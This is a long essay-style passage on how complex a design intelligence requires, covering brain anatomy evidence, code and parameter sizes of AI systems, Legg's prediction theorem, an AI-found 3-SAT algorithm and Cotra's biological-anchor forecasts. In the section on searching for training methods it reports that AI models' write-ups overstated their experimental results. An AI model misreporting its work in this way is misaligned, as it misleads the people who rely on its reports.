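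Steven Byrnes thinks that the cortex and several other structures, which make up more than nine-tenths of the brain's volume, begin life with almost no useful content and learn it with a small number of algorithms. In his view, the much smaller hypothalamus and brainstem contain a large collection of inherited circuits for things like hunger, fear and pain, which steer what the rest of the brain learns. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to understand all of the brain's inherited circuitry soon, but a machine could do intellectual work without some of it, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

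Byrnes and Hanson therefore agree that volume is a poor guide to the amount of code, and that a small part of the brain could contain most of it. They disagree about whether someone building AI needs that part.

Byrnes's main argument for a simple learning algorithm is that people can learn rocket engineering. Nothing in the lives of our distant ancestors resembled it, except in the broad sense that patterns tend to recur and things are often made of other things. An algorithm with only those assumptions built in shouldn't need to be very intricate. This is a strong reason to think that the brain doesn't rely on a separate inherited module for each subject, but a weaker reason to think that its general machinery is small. People might learn rocket engineering by combining a hundred general tools, so Hanson's picture of well-integrated tools would also explain the ability.

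### Rewired ferrets and the uniformity of the cortex

Supporters of the view that intelligence needs only a few algorithms most often cite an experiment that Mriganka Sur's group reported in *Nature* in 2000. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In an ordinary visual cortex, neighbouring groups of neurons respond to lines at particular angles and form an orderly map of those angles. As the ferrets grew, a similar map appeared in the auditory cortex. The researchers also trained the animals to respond to flashes of light, and the results suggested that the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex, at least crudely.

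This would be hard to explain if each area inherited a program for its own sense. But the new map was less orderly than the usual one, and the behavioural tests covered only very basic vision. The two areas are also closely related, since both process sensory signals. The ferret results don't show whether the parts of the cortex people use for planning or grammar follow the same principles.

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex uses one basic circuit, and that areas do different jobs mainly because their inputs and outputs differ. Most of the cortex does have the same six layers, with similar types of cell. When people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, parts of their visual cortex become active.

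Critics reply that the resemblance is only approximate. The cortex's fourth layer is thick in areas that receive signals from the senses but thin or hard to find in the area that controls movement. In monkeys, the main visual area has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as most other areas. These differences might be different settings of one algorithm or signs of different algorithms, and examining the tissue under a microscope can't show which. Even if the cortex were completely uniform, the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, would still have a completely different circuit.

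People who expect many mechanisms rely more on specialisation. Damage to one part of the temporal lobe can leave someone unable to recognise an object by sight, though they can describe it in detail. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to produce speech but affects understanding much less. These areas are in much the same places in everyone. Nielsen also cites human universals, which are complex behaviours found in every known culture. They include music, dance, a taboo on incest between mother and son, and features of language such as verbs, pronouns and swear words.

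Finding a function in the same place in most people's brains doesn't prove that the area has an inherited program of its own. Literate people recognise written words in roughly the same place in the brain, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a reading area. That place probably suits reading because of its connections to vision and language. Young children who lose a language area can often learn to speak with other parts of the brain, which also suggests that much of what such an area contains is learned. Universals could similarly come from shared needs; for example, any language has to refer to actions. An incest taboo is harder to explain that way, and may well depend on the kind of inherited circuit that Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

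This evidence suggests that a brain uses more than one algorithm but not a separate one for every skill, though it doesn't settle the exact number. A single algorithm can't account for the cerebellum and the inherited drives as well as the cortex, and a separate program for every skill can't account for reading or the results of the ferret experiments.

### Counting the parts of an AI system

AI systems provide a more direct test, because people can inspect all their code. The amount of code an AI system needs depends on which parts the count includes, because the parts differ greatly in size.

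The program that trains the network and runs it can be the shortest part. One complete example, microgpt, is 200 lines long. It reads 32,000 names, gives each letter a number, and sets up 4,192 parameters at random. It then takes one name at a time and predicts each letter from the ones before it. After each name, it works out how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, and adjusts them all slightly. At first the model does no better than choosing at random among 27 symbols (the alphabet and a marker for the ends of names). After a thousand names, its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 11. It can then invent names such as "kamon" and "karia".

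In *microgpt*, a guide to the program, Karpathy wrote that ChatGPT runs on the same core loop at a vastly larger scale. He wrote that a commercial system also needs, among other things, trillions of words of carefully filtered text, code that spreads the work over thousands of processors, further training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and more engineering to serve millions of users. By his account, none of this changes the core algorithm.

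Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is closer to a usable chatbot. According to Willison's *nanochat* (2025), it has about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, for training the model, running it and serving a web page for chatting. The model has about 561 million parameters and is trained on about 24 gigabytes of text. Training takes four hours on eight rented processors and costs about $100. The model can hold a simple conversation, although its answer to a question from Willison about dogs included a false claim to be a vet.

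At 40 characters a line, nanochat's code would take up about 320 kilobytes. Its parameters take up 1.1 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 3,500 times as much. Nanochat has 40 times as many lines of code as microgpt but 134,000 times as many parameters.

Most of those extra parameters don't require any extra code. The size of microgpt's network depends on a few numbers near the top of the program. Changing the number of layers from 1 to 20 and the width from 16 to 1,280, as in nanochat, would give it about 393 million parameters. But training on a thousand names, which took Karpathy's laptop about a minute, would then take about two months, even if the computer had enough memory. Much of the additional code in real systems is there to avoid such delays.

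The training code relies on other software for much of that work. nanochat uses PyTorch, a library that handles large tables of numbers, and code that controls the graphics processors. Such systems usually run on Linux, whose kernel has 32.4 million lines of code. The kernel is by far the largest part of the system's code, but very little of it relates to AI. microgpt doesn't use PyTorch, but it still needs a Python interpreter and an operating system.

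Another part, often called the harness, is the software through which a model acts. It gives the model instructions, passes the model's commands to other programs, and returns the results. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The leak didn't include the parameters of the Claude model.

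A harness can also be tiny. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and start it. In July 2025, SWE-bench, which tests how well AI systems fix problems in real software, announced that this program had solved 65 per cent of the 500 problems in one version of the test. mini-swe-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent* reports 74 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later that year. The harness was still about the same length, so most of the improvement probably came from the new model's parameters.

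*Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven such agents. The longest was roughly a thousand times the length of the shortest, yet more elaborate control code did not predict better results. The agents' developers reported these scores on the same 500 problems in spring 2026:

- OpenHands: 77.6 per cent
- mini-SWE-agent: at least 74 per cent
- Claude Code: 72.7 per cent
- Codex: 69.1 per cent

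The agents used different models, so the scores don't show how much each harness contributed, but a good score clearly doesn't require hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Most of the code in the commercial agents is for safety, convenience and extensions. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for the screens and apps that people use.

| Part | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, shortest complete example | microgpt | About 200 lines |
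| Training code and web page for a simple chatbot | nanochat | About 8,000 lines |
| Software underneath | Linux kernel only | 32.4 million lines |
| Training data | nanochat | About 24 gigabytes |
| Parameters of a small model | nanochat | 561 million, or 1.1 gigabytes |
| Parameters of a large model | Kimi K2 | About a trillion, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits each |
| Harness, shortest example | mini-SWE-agent | About 100 lines for the core |
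| Harness of a commercial product | Claude Code | About 500,000 lines |

The leading companies don't publish their training code. It must be far longer than nanochat's, given everything on Karpathy's list, but outsiders don't know whether it has a hundred thousand lines or several million.

### Checking the predictions

Nielsen's doubt about a thousand-line program is still justified if the program has to work as a whole. He defined intelligence as matching or exceeding human thought, but microgpt only generates made-up names. Even nanochat, which is much less capable than a commercial chatbot, has eight times as many lines as his limit.

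He looks much less right if we count only the learning algorithm. The 200 lines of microgpt contain the core method behind the large language models that now write software and do other skilled work. His doubt that an intelligent network could be really easy to describe has held up worst. The part of microgpt that defines the network, including three helper functions, is fewer than 50 lines long. Commercial models vary the design, but Karpathy says the basic structure is the same. A stricter reader could object that a description of an intelligent network must include its parameters, which would make the description of Kimi K2 2 terabytes long.

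Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines is plausible for the training code of a moderately capable system, since nanochat needs only 8,000. We can't check the estimate for the best systems. Their success also doesn't confirm his guess about missing insights, because he didn't think networks of this kind were enough. He told Fridman that the models of 2022 were still far from a being that keeps learning throughout its life, and he considered long-term memory a large missing piece.

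Hanson expected emulations to come first because he thought researchers would have to understand the brain's many parts one by one. Emulation is now far behind AI. Researchers have finished connectomes only for small animals, while AI systems fix faults in large programs they have never seen. People still disagree about whether any current system is at a human level, so emulation could still come first, but that would take an extraordinary reversal.

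His claim about the amount of content has held up better than his forecast. "Content matters more than architecture," he wrote, and the figures for nanochat and mini-SWE-agent support him if parameters count as content. Capable models do contain an enormous amount of detail, but he was wrong about how people would produce it. He used lines of code to measure how much somebody has to understand, but nobody had to understand a trillion parameters before training them, and researchers still understand only a small fraction of what those parameters do. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested to him in 2016 that a few learning algorithms produce a complicated system, and that view is much closer to what happened.

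Hanson's expectation of many small improvements also has some support. Karpathy's list includes better ways of recording a word's position, forms of attention (the step in which a model draws on earlier words) that need less computation, networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, and precise settings for training. Each change is modest, and developers have accumulated a great many. An estimate of the work based on microgpt alone would leave these improvements out.

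### Why very powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a theorem that seems to rule out a simple algorithm for intelligence. The theorem is about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

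The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most n bits. If p is such a predictor, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a billion bits of complexity must itself have a complexity of about a billion bits.

The proof turns any predictor into a program that runs it, outputs the opposite of its guess, adds that digit to the sequence, and repeats. The predictor gets every digit wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor of a million bits therefore fails on some sequence that a program of little more than a million bits can generate. Making the guesses random doesn't help, because the program can output whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability.

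Legg also proved that predictors this powerful exist and need only slightly more than n bits. The results extend to machines that act to earn rewards, since such machines have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

Legg's theorem applies to programs that learn from data, because it already allows predictors unlimited data and time. The training code of any language model must therefore fail on some fairly simple sequences. But the theorem requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those constructed to make the predictor wrong, and people don't need a machine to predict those.

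A short program can still learn many sequences that are much more complex than itself. Suppose a sequence repeats one block of a billion random digits forever. A predictor of a few lines can look for repetition, and once it has seen the block it will make no more mistakes. It gets the billion digits from the sequence, so anyone who wanted to use it on another computer that hadn't seen the sequence would have to send the block along with the program.

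Training code and parameters are related in much the same way. The code is short, and training fills the parameters with information from the data. The complexity of the trained network has a limit like the one for the brain:

K(trained network) ≤ training code + training data + random choices,

plus a small constant. For nanochat, the 320 kilobytes of code hardly affect this limit, since the data take up 24 gigabytes. A trained network can therefore be very complex, as Hanson and Minsky would expect, even if the algorithm that trained it is as short as Carmack or Byrnes would expect.

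Legg found a second way in which simple predictors do better than the theorem suggests. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next digit. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

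This predictor is too slow to use. To guess the 101st digit, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. The theorem places no limit on running time, so it can't show how long a program has to be to predict well at a reasonable speed, which is what AI developers need to know. Much of the code that commercial systems have and microgpt lacks is there to save time.

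Beyond a certain complexity, no fixed set of mathematical axioms can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even when it does. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about three lines of code, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. He therefore thought that the development of very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. AI developers do work largely by experiment, though for more practical reasons. As Karpathy explains, a wrong setting in a large training run can waste millions of dollars, so teams try out their settings on smaller models first.

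## From a complexity figure to a forecast of engineering difficulty

A short training program can produce an enormous network, so the same AI system can yield both a very small complexity figure and a very large one. People have used figures of both sizes to predict how hard AGI will be to build. Some argue that the brain's design is small and therefore within reach, and others that the brain is so complex that AGI must be far off. Forecasters have also used a biological quantity, such as the amount of computation a brain does, as a target and estimated when AI developers will reach it. All these arguments need premises beyond the figure itself.

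### Small designs can be hard to find

Kurzweil thought people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, partly because the genome is so small. Even if he was right that the innate design is short, and that a machine needs only such a design and an education, it doesn't follow that anyone can find the design soon.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and any of them might be the right program. At 100 bits, which is less than one short line of Python, testing them all at a billion billion strings a second would take about 40,000 years. Karpathy's microgpt has 200 lines, or about 64,000 bits at 40 characters a line, and the number of strings of that length has more than 19,000 digits. People discussing Kurzweil's dispute with Myers raised this objection at the time, asking why anyone should be able to produce the right million lines within twenty years, even if a million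 lines are enough to simulate a brain.

Blind search is the worst case, though, and program length overstates the difficulty of even that, because many different programs do the same job. If one in every 2ᵏ programs works, finding one takes about 2ᵏ guesses, however long the programs are. Programmers also learn from their failures. A lock with 20 ten-digit dials has 10²⁰ combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 200 tries. Training methods give similar feedback to some extent, since a partly good method usually produces a partly good network. Turing relied on this when he hoped that an experimenter could improve a child machine faster than evolution could. How long a search takes depends mostly on how much programmers learn from each failed attempt, and you can't tell that from the length of the finished program.

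### The 3-SAT algorithm

In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm for 3-SAT that people had missed for decades. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether you can set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Their exponential time hypothesis says that there is some number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies in computer science and biology relied on it. OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October that takes

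2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, and Anthropic published one with the same bound. The O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that the exponent is still close enough to n to leave an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 standing.

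Specialists quickly simplified the discovery. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs designed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. A month later, Cook (2026) described another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could evidently understand an argument of this kind once they had seen one, but nobody had found it for 27 years.

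Part of the reason may be that few people were looking, since most of the field had built on the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known exception, told AFP that he felt vindicated. We also know of this case only because the search succeeded. We have no list of the short algorithms that nobody has found, so we can't judge from one success how common they are.

The algorithm that people had overlooked would not have made a useful program. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base two, so even if the constant were 1, the exponent would be only 3 per cent lower than for trying every setting. The real constants are far worse. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves the method and calculates how large a problem must be before it overtakes the best earlier methods. In the most favourable version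 of 3-SAT considered, the problem needs at least about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, which is far more than Edelman's figure for the particles in the universe. For 3-SAT in general, the paper proves that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The algorithm was especially hard to find by experiment because it is slower than earlier methods on any formula that fits in a computer. Timing programs and keeping the faster ones would never have led anyone to it.

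### Searching for a training method

The search for AGI is more like a search for better training methods, at which AI systems have had less success. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

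Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task. So some of the difficulty seems to lie in getting the details right once the idea is known, which a line count would not measure either.

Mathematics may suit AI systems better because its results are easier to check. OpenAI published its 3-SAT result with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Checking a training method requires training networks with it, which costs money, and a gain on small networks may disappear on large ones. This is a guess from very few cases, but it is consistent with AI systems settling a famous question in theoretical computer science in the same month that they failed to match one human improvement in machine learning.

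People who expect a small design can reasonably reply that they were mostly arguing against the idea that human-level AI would need trillions of lines of rules. If a programmer writes 50 lines a day, a typical rate before AI agents, and works 250 days a year, a trillion lines would take 80 million person-years. The 54 million lines at the top of the range derived from the genome would take about 4,300, which a large company could pay for. Like COCOMO and Turing's estimate, this calculation covers only the writing. The small figure is a good answer to anyone who thinks the code for AGI would be too long to write, but it doesn't help predict when somebody will know what to write.

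### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, one of the founders of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued from the brain's complexity to the opposite conclusion. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, were answering Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass people by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument in steps, which come down to these:

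1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.

The last step rests mainly on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so progress slows down. They thought the brain was a particularly bad case. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their contrast between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and the brain, where evolution and environmental factors have refined "every individual structure and neural circuit". Kling thinks macroeconomics has the same problem. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified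 it, and another answered that Newton had uncovered previously unknown complexity.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that specifying every circuit separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

Kurzweil's reply rules out a brain with trillions of separately designed circuits, so it refutes Allen and Greaves if by "structures" they meant individual synapses. But it leaves room for thousands of structures, such as regions and types of cell. If there were 5,000, Kurzweil's own figure of 25 megabytes would allow 5,000 bytes for each, or about 200 of his lines of code, and neuroscientists would need a long time to work out 5,000 different programs of that length. Allen and Greaves also gave part of the credit to environmental factors,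 which the genome does not limit.

Neither position is enough to predict a date. AI Impacts observes that Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the distance as long but measured neither, so you can't tell from their description whether researchers will cover that distance by a particular year.

### Learning how a microprocessor works

Allen and Greaves thought that people could not create the software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". A lot of later work bears on how hard that understanding is to get and whether it is necessary.

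Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip with 3,510 transistors, as it ran three early video games. They disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage one small part of an animal's brain, and found that nearly half made no difference to any game and nearly half stopped all three. A few stopped only one game. A careless researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specialized for *Donkey Kong*, although each transistor does a small logical job unrelated to any particular game.

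Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the transistors' activity. They found a few real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations, but nothing like an engineer's account of how the chip carries out instructions. They had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor at once, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain.

The study partly supports the complexity brake, because understanding a system from the outside turned out to be very hard. But it also weakens the argument. The chip is tiny by any measure of complexity, so scientists' failure so far to understand the brain is poor evidence that its design is large. And the chip's engineers designed it without any of these methods, so building a system is a different job from working out how an existing one functions. Some of the methods may also suit brains better than chips, because brains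 tolerate a lot of damage, as Edelman and Tononi emphasised, while a chip often fails completely when one part does.

### Copying a worm

The writer Lincoln Cannon thought copying, the second route on Allen and Greaves's list, would get around their objection. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. According to AI Impacts's summary, Allen and Greaves held that even a good scan is not enough, because you also need to know how the scanned parts behave.

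The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious test because it has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. Zhao and colleagues' *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes one of the fullest models so far. It joins 136 model neurons to a simulated body with muscles, which wriggles through a fluid towards food. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and it covers finding food but not learning or laying eggs. The map doesn't record how strong the connections are, so Zhao and colleagues had to adjust the strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

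Even the wiring is an unreliable guide to what the neurons do. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons release molecules that act on cells they have no synapses with.

Forty years of work on the worm's 302 neurons supports Allen and Greaves on this point. But the knowledge researchers lack is about synapses and molecules. Somebody who knew how every type of cell behaved could run a copy of the worm without a theory of how it decides where to go, so Cannon was right that copying needs less understanding than explaining.

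Research on the fruit fly also gives him some support. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly's brain from its connectome, using the same very simple rule for every neuron. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly put out its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Feeding relies on a short path from a sense to a muscle, and the method may work much less well for behaviour that depends on the fly's internal condition or its past.

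The small genome should make copying the brain somewhat easier, as one of the people discussing Kurzweil and Myers noticed. If development can't specify each connection exactly, a copy that gets many of them slightly wrong should still work. But a few connections may have to be exactly right, and nobody knows which. This leeway also applies only to copying a generic human brain, since a copy of a particular person would need that person's memories.

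### Building without understanding

Researchers made the most progress by building AI from scratch, without waiting for a theory of cognition. They knew how to train networks and found out by experiment which ones were worth training. The trained networks now do intellectual work that nobody wrote rules for.

The papers that followed the 3-SAT result give some idea of how broad that work has become. Majdoddin chose the questions and decided on every statement in his paper. Under his direction, Anthropic's Claude models searched the literature, developed proofs, wrote and ran the programs for the calculations, and drafted the text. Brunner and colleagues at MIT used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to find related work and check details of proofs, and they mention a "recent flood of AI-based mathematical breakthroughs". Impagliazzo told AFP that AI would probably take over most of the solving and leave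 people to verify and explain, at least until the following year.

The claim that people had to understand cognition first, which Hanson largely shared, has therefore not held up. The complexity brake may still be real, since researchers still can't explain most of what goes on in large networks, much as Allen and Greaves would have predicted. But the brake slows explanation, and developers have been able to build these networks without explaining how they work.

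Allen and Greaves could answer that they were writing about machines far beyond human ability, and that 2045 is still 19 years away. Their conclusion could turn out to be right for some other reason. For example, progress might slow well short of what Kurzweil had in mind if AI systems continue to struggle to invent new training methods. A figure for the brain's complexity would not have predicted that difficulty in AI research.

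### Biological anchors

The most careful attempt to use biology to forecast a date for transformative AI is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and later writers usually treat it as equivalent to AGI. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI, and then when developers could afford that much computation.

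Nobody knew how much training AGI would need, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. *1.A4 Forecasting*, a textbook appendix on her report, gives the middle estimate for each and the weight she put on it:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
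| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from brief episodes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from longer episodes | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from very long episodes | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

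The horizon is how much experience the network needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Someone learning to catch a ball gets feedback in a second, but someone learning to run a company may wait years. To compare networks with people, Cotra measured experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a network takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, about three or four words of text.

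Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably match the brain, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. The lifetime anchor's middle estimate is 10,000 times larger, because things people build usually work less efficiently than their natural counterparts.

The evolution anchor estimates how much computation it took to find the brain's design, which the argument from the genome leaves out. The calculation treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. This estimate may be far higher than what people would need, because evolution searches without tracing why designs fail.

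### The genome anchor

The genome has about 775 million bytes, so this anchor implies a network of about 775 million parameters. The largest networks have more than a thousand times that many. Karpathy's nanochat has nearly three-quarters of the anchor's number but can hold only a simple conversation, so it would come close to refuting the anchor if the anchor were only a claim about the number of parameters.

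But the amount of training matters at least as much. In outline, the calculation is

training operations = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per episode × number of episodes,

and a network with more parameters needs more episodes. The anchor assumes that the small network does as much computation per subjective second as a brain. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, a total of 10³³ leaves

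10³³ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁸ subjective seconds,

or about 32 billion years of experience. Nanochat's 24 gigabytes of text contain roughly 4 billion words, which a person could read in about 36 years without stopping. It also does only about five billion operations per subjective second. Nobody has trained anything like the system that the genome anchor describes, so nanochat's failings don't count against it.

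The long training follows from treating the parameters like a genome. An ordinary language model's parameters hold learned content instead of innate design, so the comparison makes sense only if training works like evolution. One episode would then be something like an animal's life, in which the network has to learn about its surroundings from scratch. The parameters would store only the ability to learn. *1.A4 Forecasting* describes the anchor's assumption that developers could search for this ability much more efficiently than evolution did, because they can calculate which way to adjust each parameter.

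Developers have mostly not taken this route. They train large networks on text and store the content directly in the parameters, so neither their success nor nanochat's failings settle whether the genome anchor is right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

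The example is a little unfair, because computers have always had 20 watts available, whereas AI systems have improved as developers used more computation to train them. Aircraft might be a closer comparison. They had to produce enough lift for their weight, as birds do, but nobody could have calculated the year of the first flight from a bird's muscles. If a biological quantity limits progress, matching it might indicate roughly when a technology becomes possible, but someone still has to invent it.

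Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them before then. He concluded that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

### How the forecast has done

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks Cotra got most of the difficult parts right, including that spending on data centres would grow hugely and that progress would follow computation. But her main forecast put AGI in the 2050s, and he reports that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

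He blames the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in a later model. A 2025 review by John Crox, using figures from Epoch AI, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Raw computation alone grew about 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra had expected for the total, and better algorithms made each operation about three times as useful each year.

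Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and they improved by 200 per cent a year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match one 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68 per cent a year, but she lowered it because she thought progress on a less clearly defined goal would be slower. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

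A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. Alexander says the distance to cross was about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020. At a constant rate, the time needed is

at 3.6-fold a year: 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 2042

at 10.7-fold a year: 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years, or 2032.

Cotra's own dates were later because she used a range of requirements and did not expect growth to stay constant. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

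An error in the biological quantity changes the date less than you might expect. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date moves back by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which shifts the date by nine years at the slower rate and about five at the faster, so Alexander goes a bit too far in concluding that the choice of horizon hardly affects the result.

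Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to AGI arriving by the date in the middle of today's estimates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did.

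### A reply to Alexander

A rejoinder to Alexander's review, also from 2026, defended Yudkowsky. People can often estimate an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But the errors stay small only if every guess has some connection to the truth. According to the rejoinder, some of Cotra's guesses had no such connection, as shown by an anchor made up almost entirely of nematodes.

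Alexander said the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. According to the rejoinder, this may be true but isn't reassuring. If an economist's best and worst cases for next year were both absurd, you would also doubt the middle estimate, even if removing them left it unchanged. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, since an average that stays the same without the extremes can still be wrong.

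The two sides also disagree about whether the new method that Yudkowsky expected has already arrived. Since 2024, developers have gotten much better results by letting a model work longer on each question. The rejoinder estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations each took about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the improvement came from something that Cotra's model did not track. Alexander accepts that progress sped up in 2024 but thinks the change was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. A defender of Cotra in the same discussion added that longer answers cost money every time, and soon cost more than hiring a person, so the gain was worth perhaps two years of ordinary progress.

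Yudkowsky's forecast of an earlier date has done better than Cotra's, regardless of who was right about the cause. Crox and Alexander could check how fast computation grew, but the anchors themselves remain almost untested, because nobody can check how much computation AGI needs until people agree that it has been built. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it would have passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and would reach the genome anchor in about 2030.
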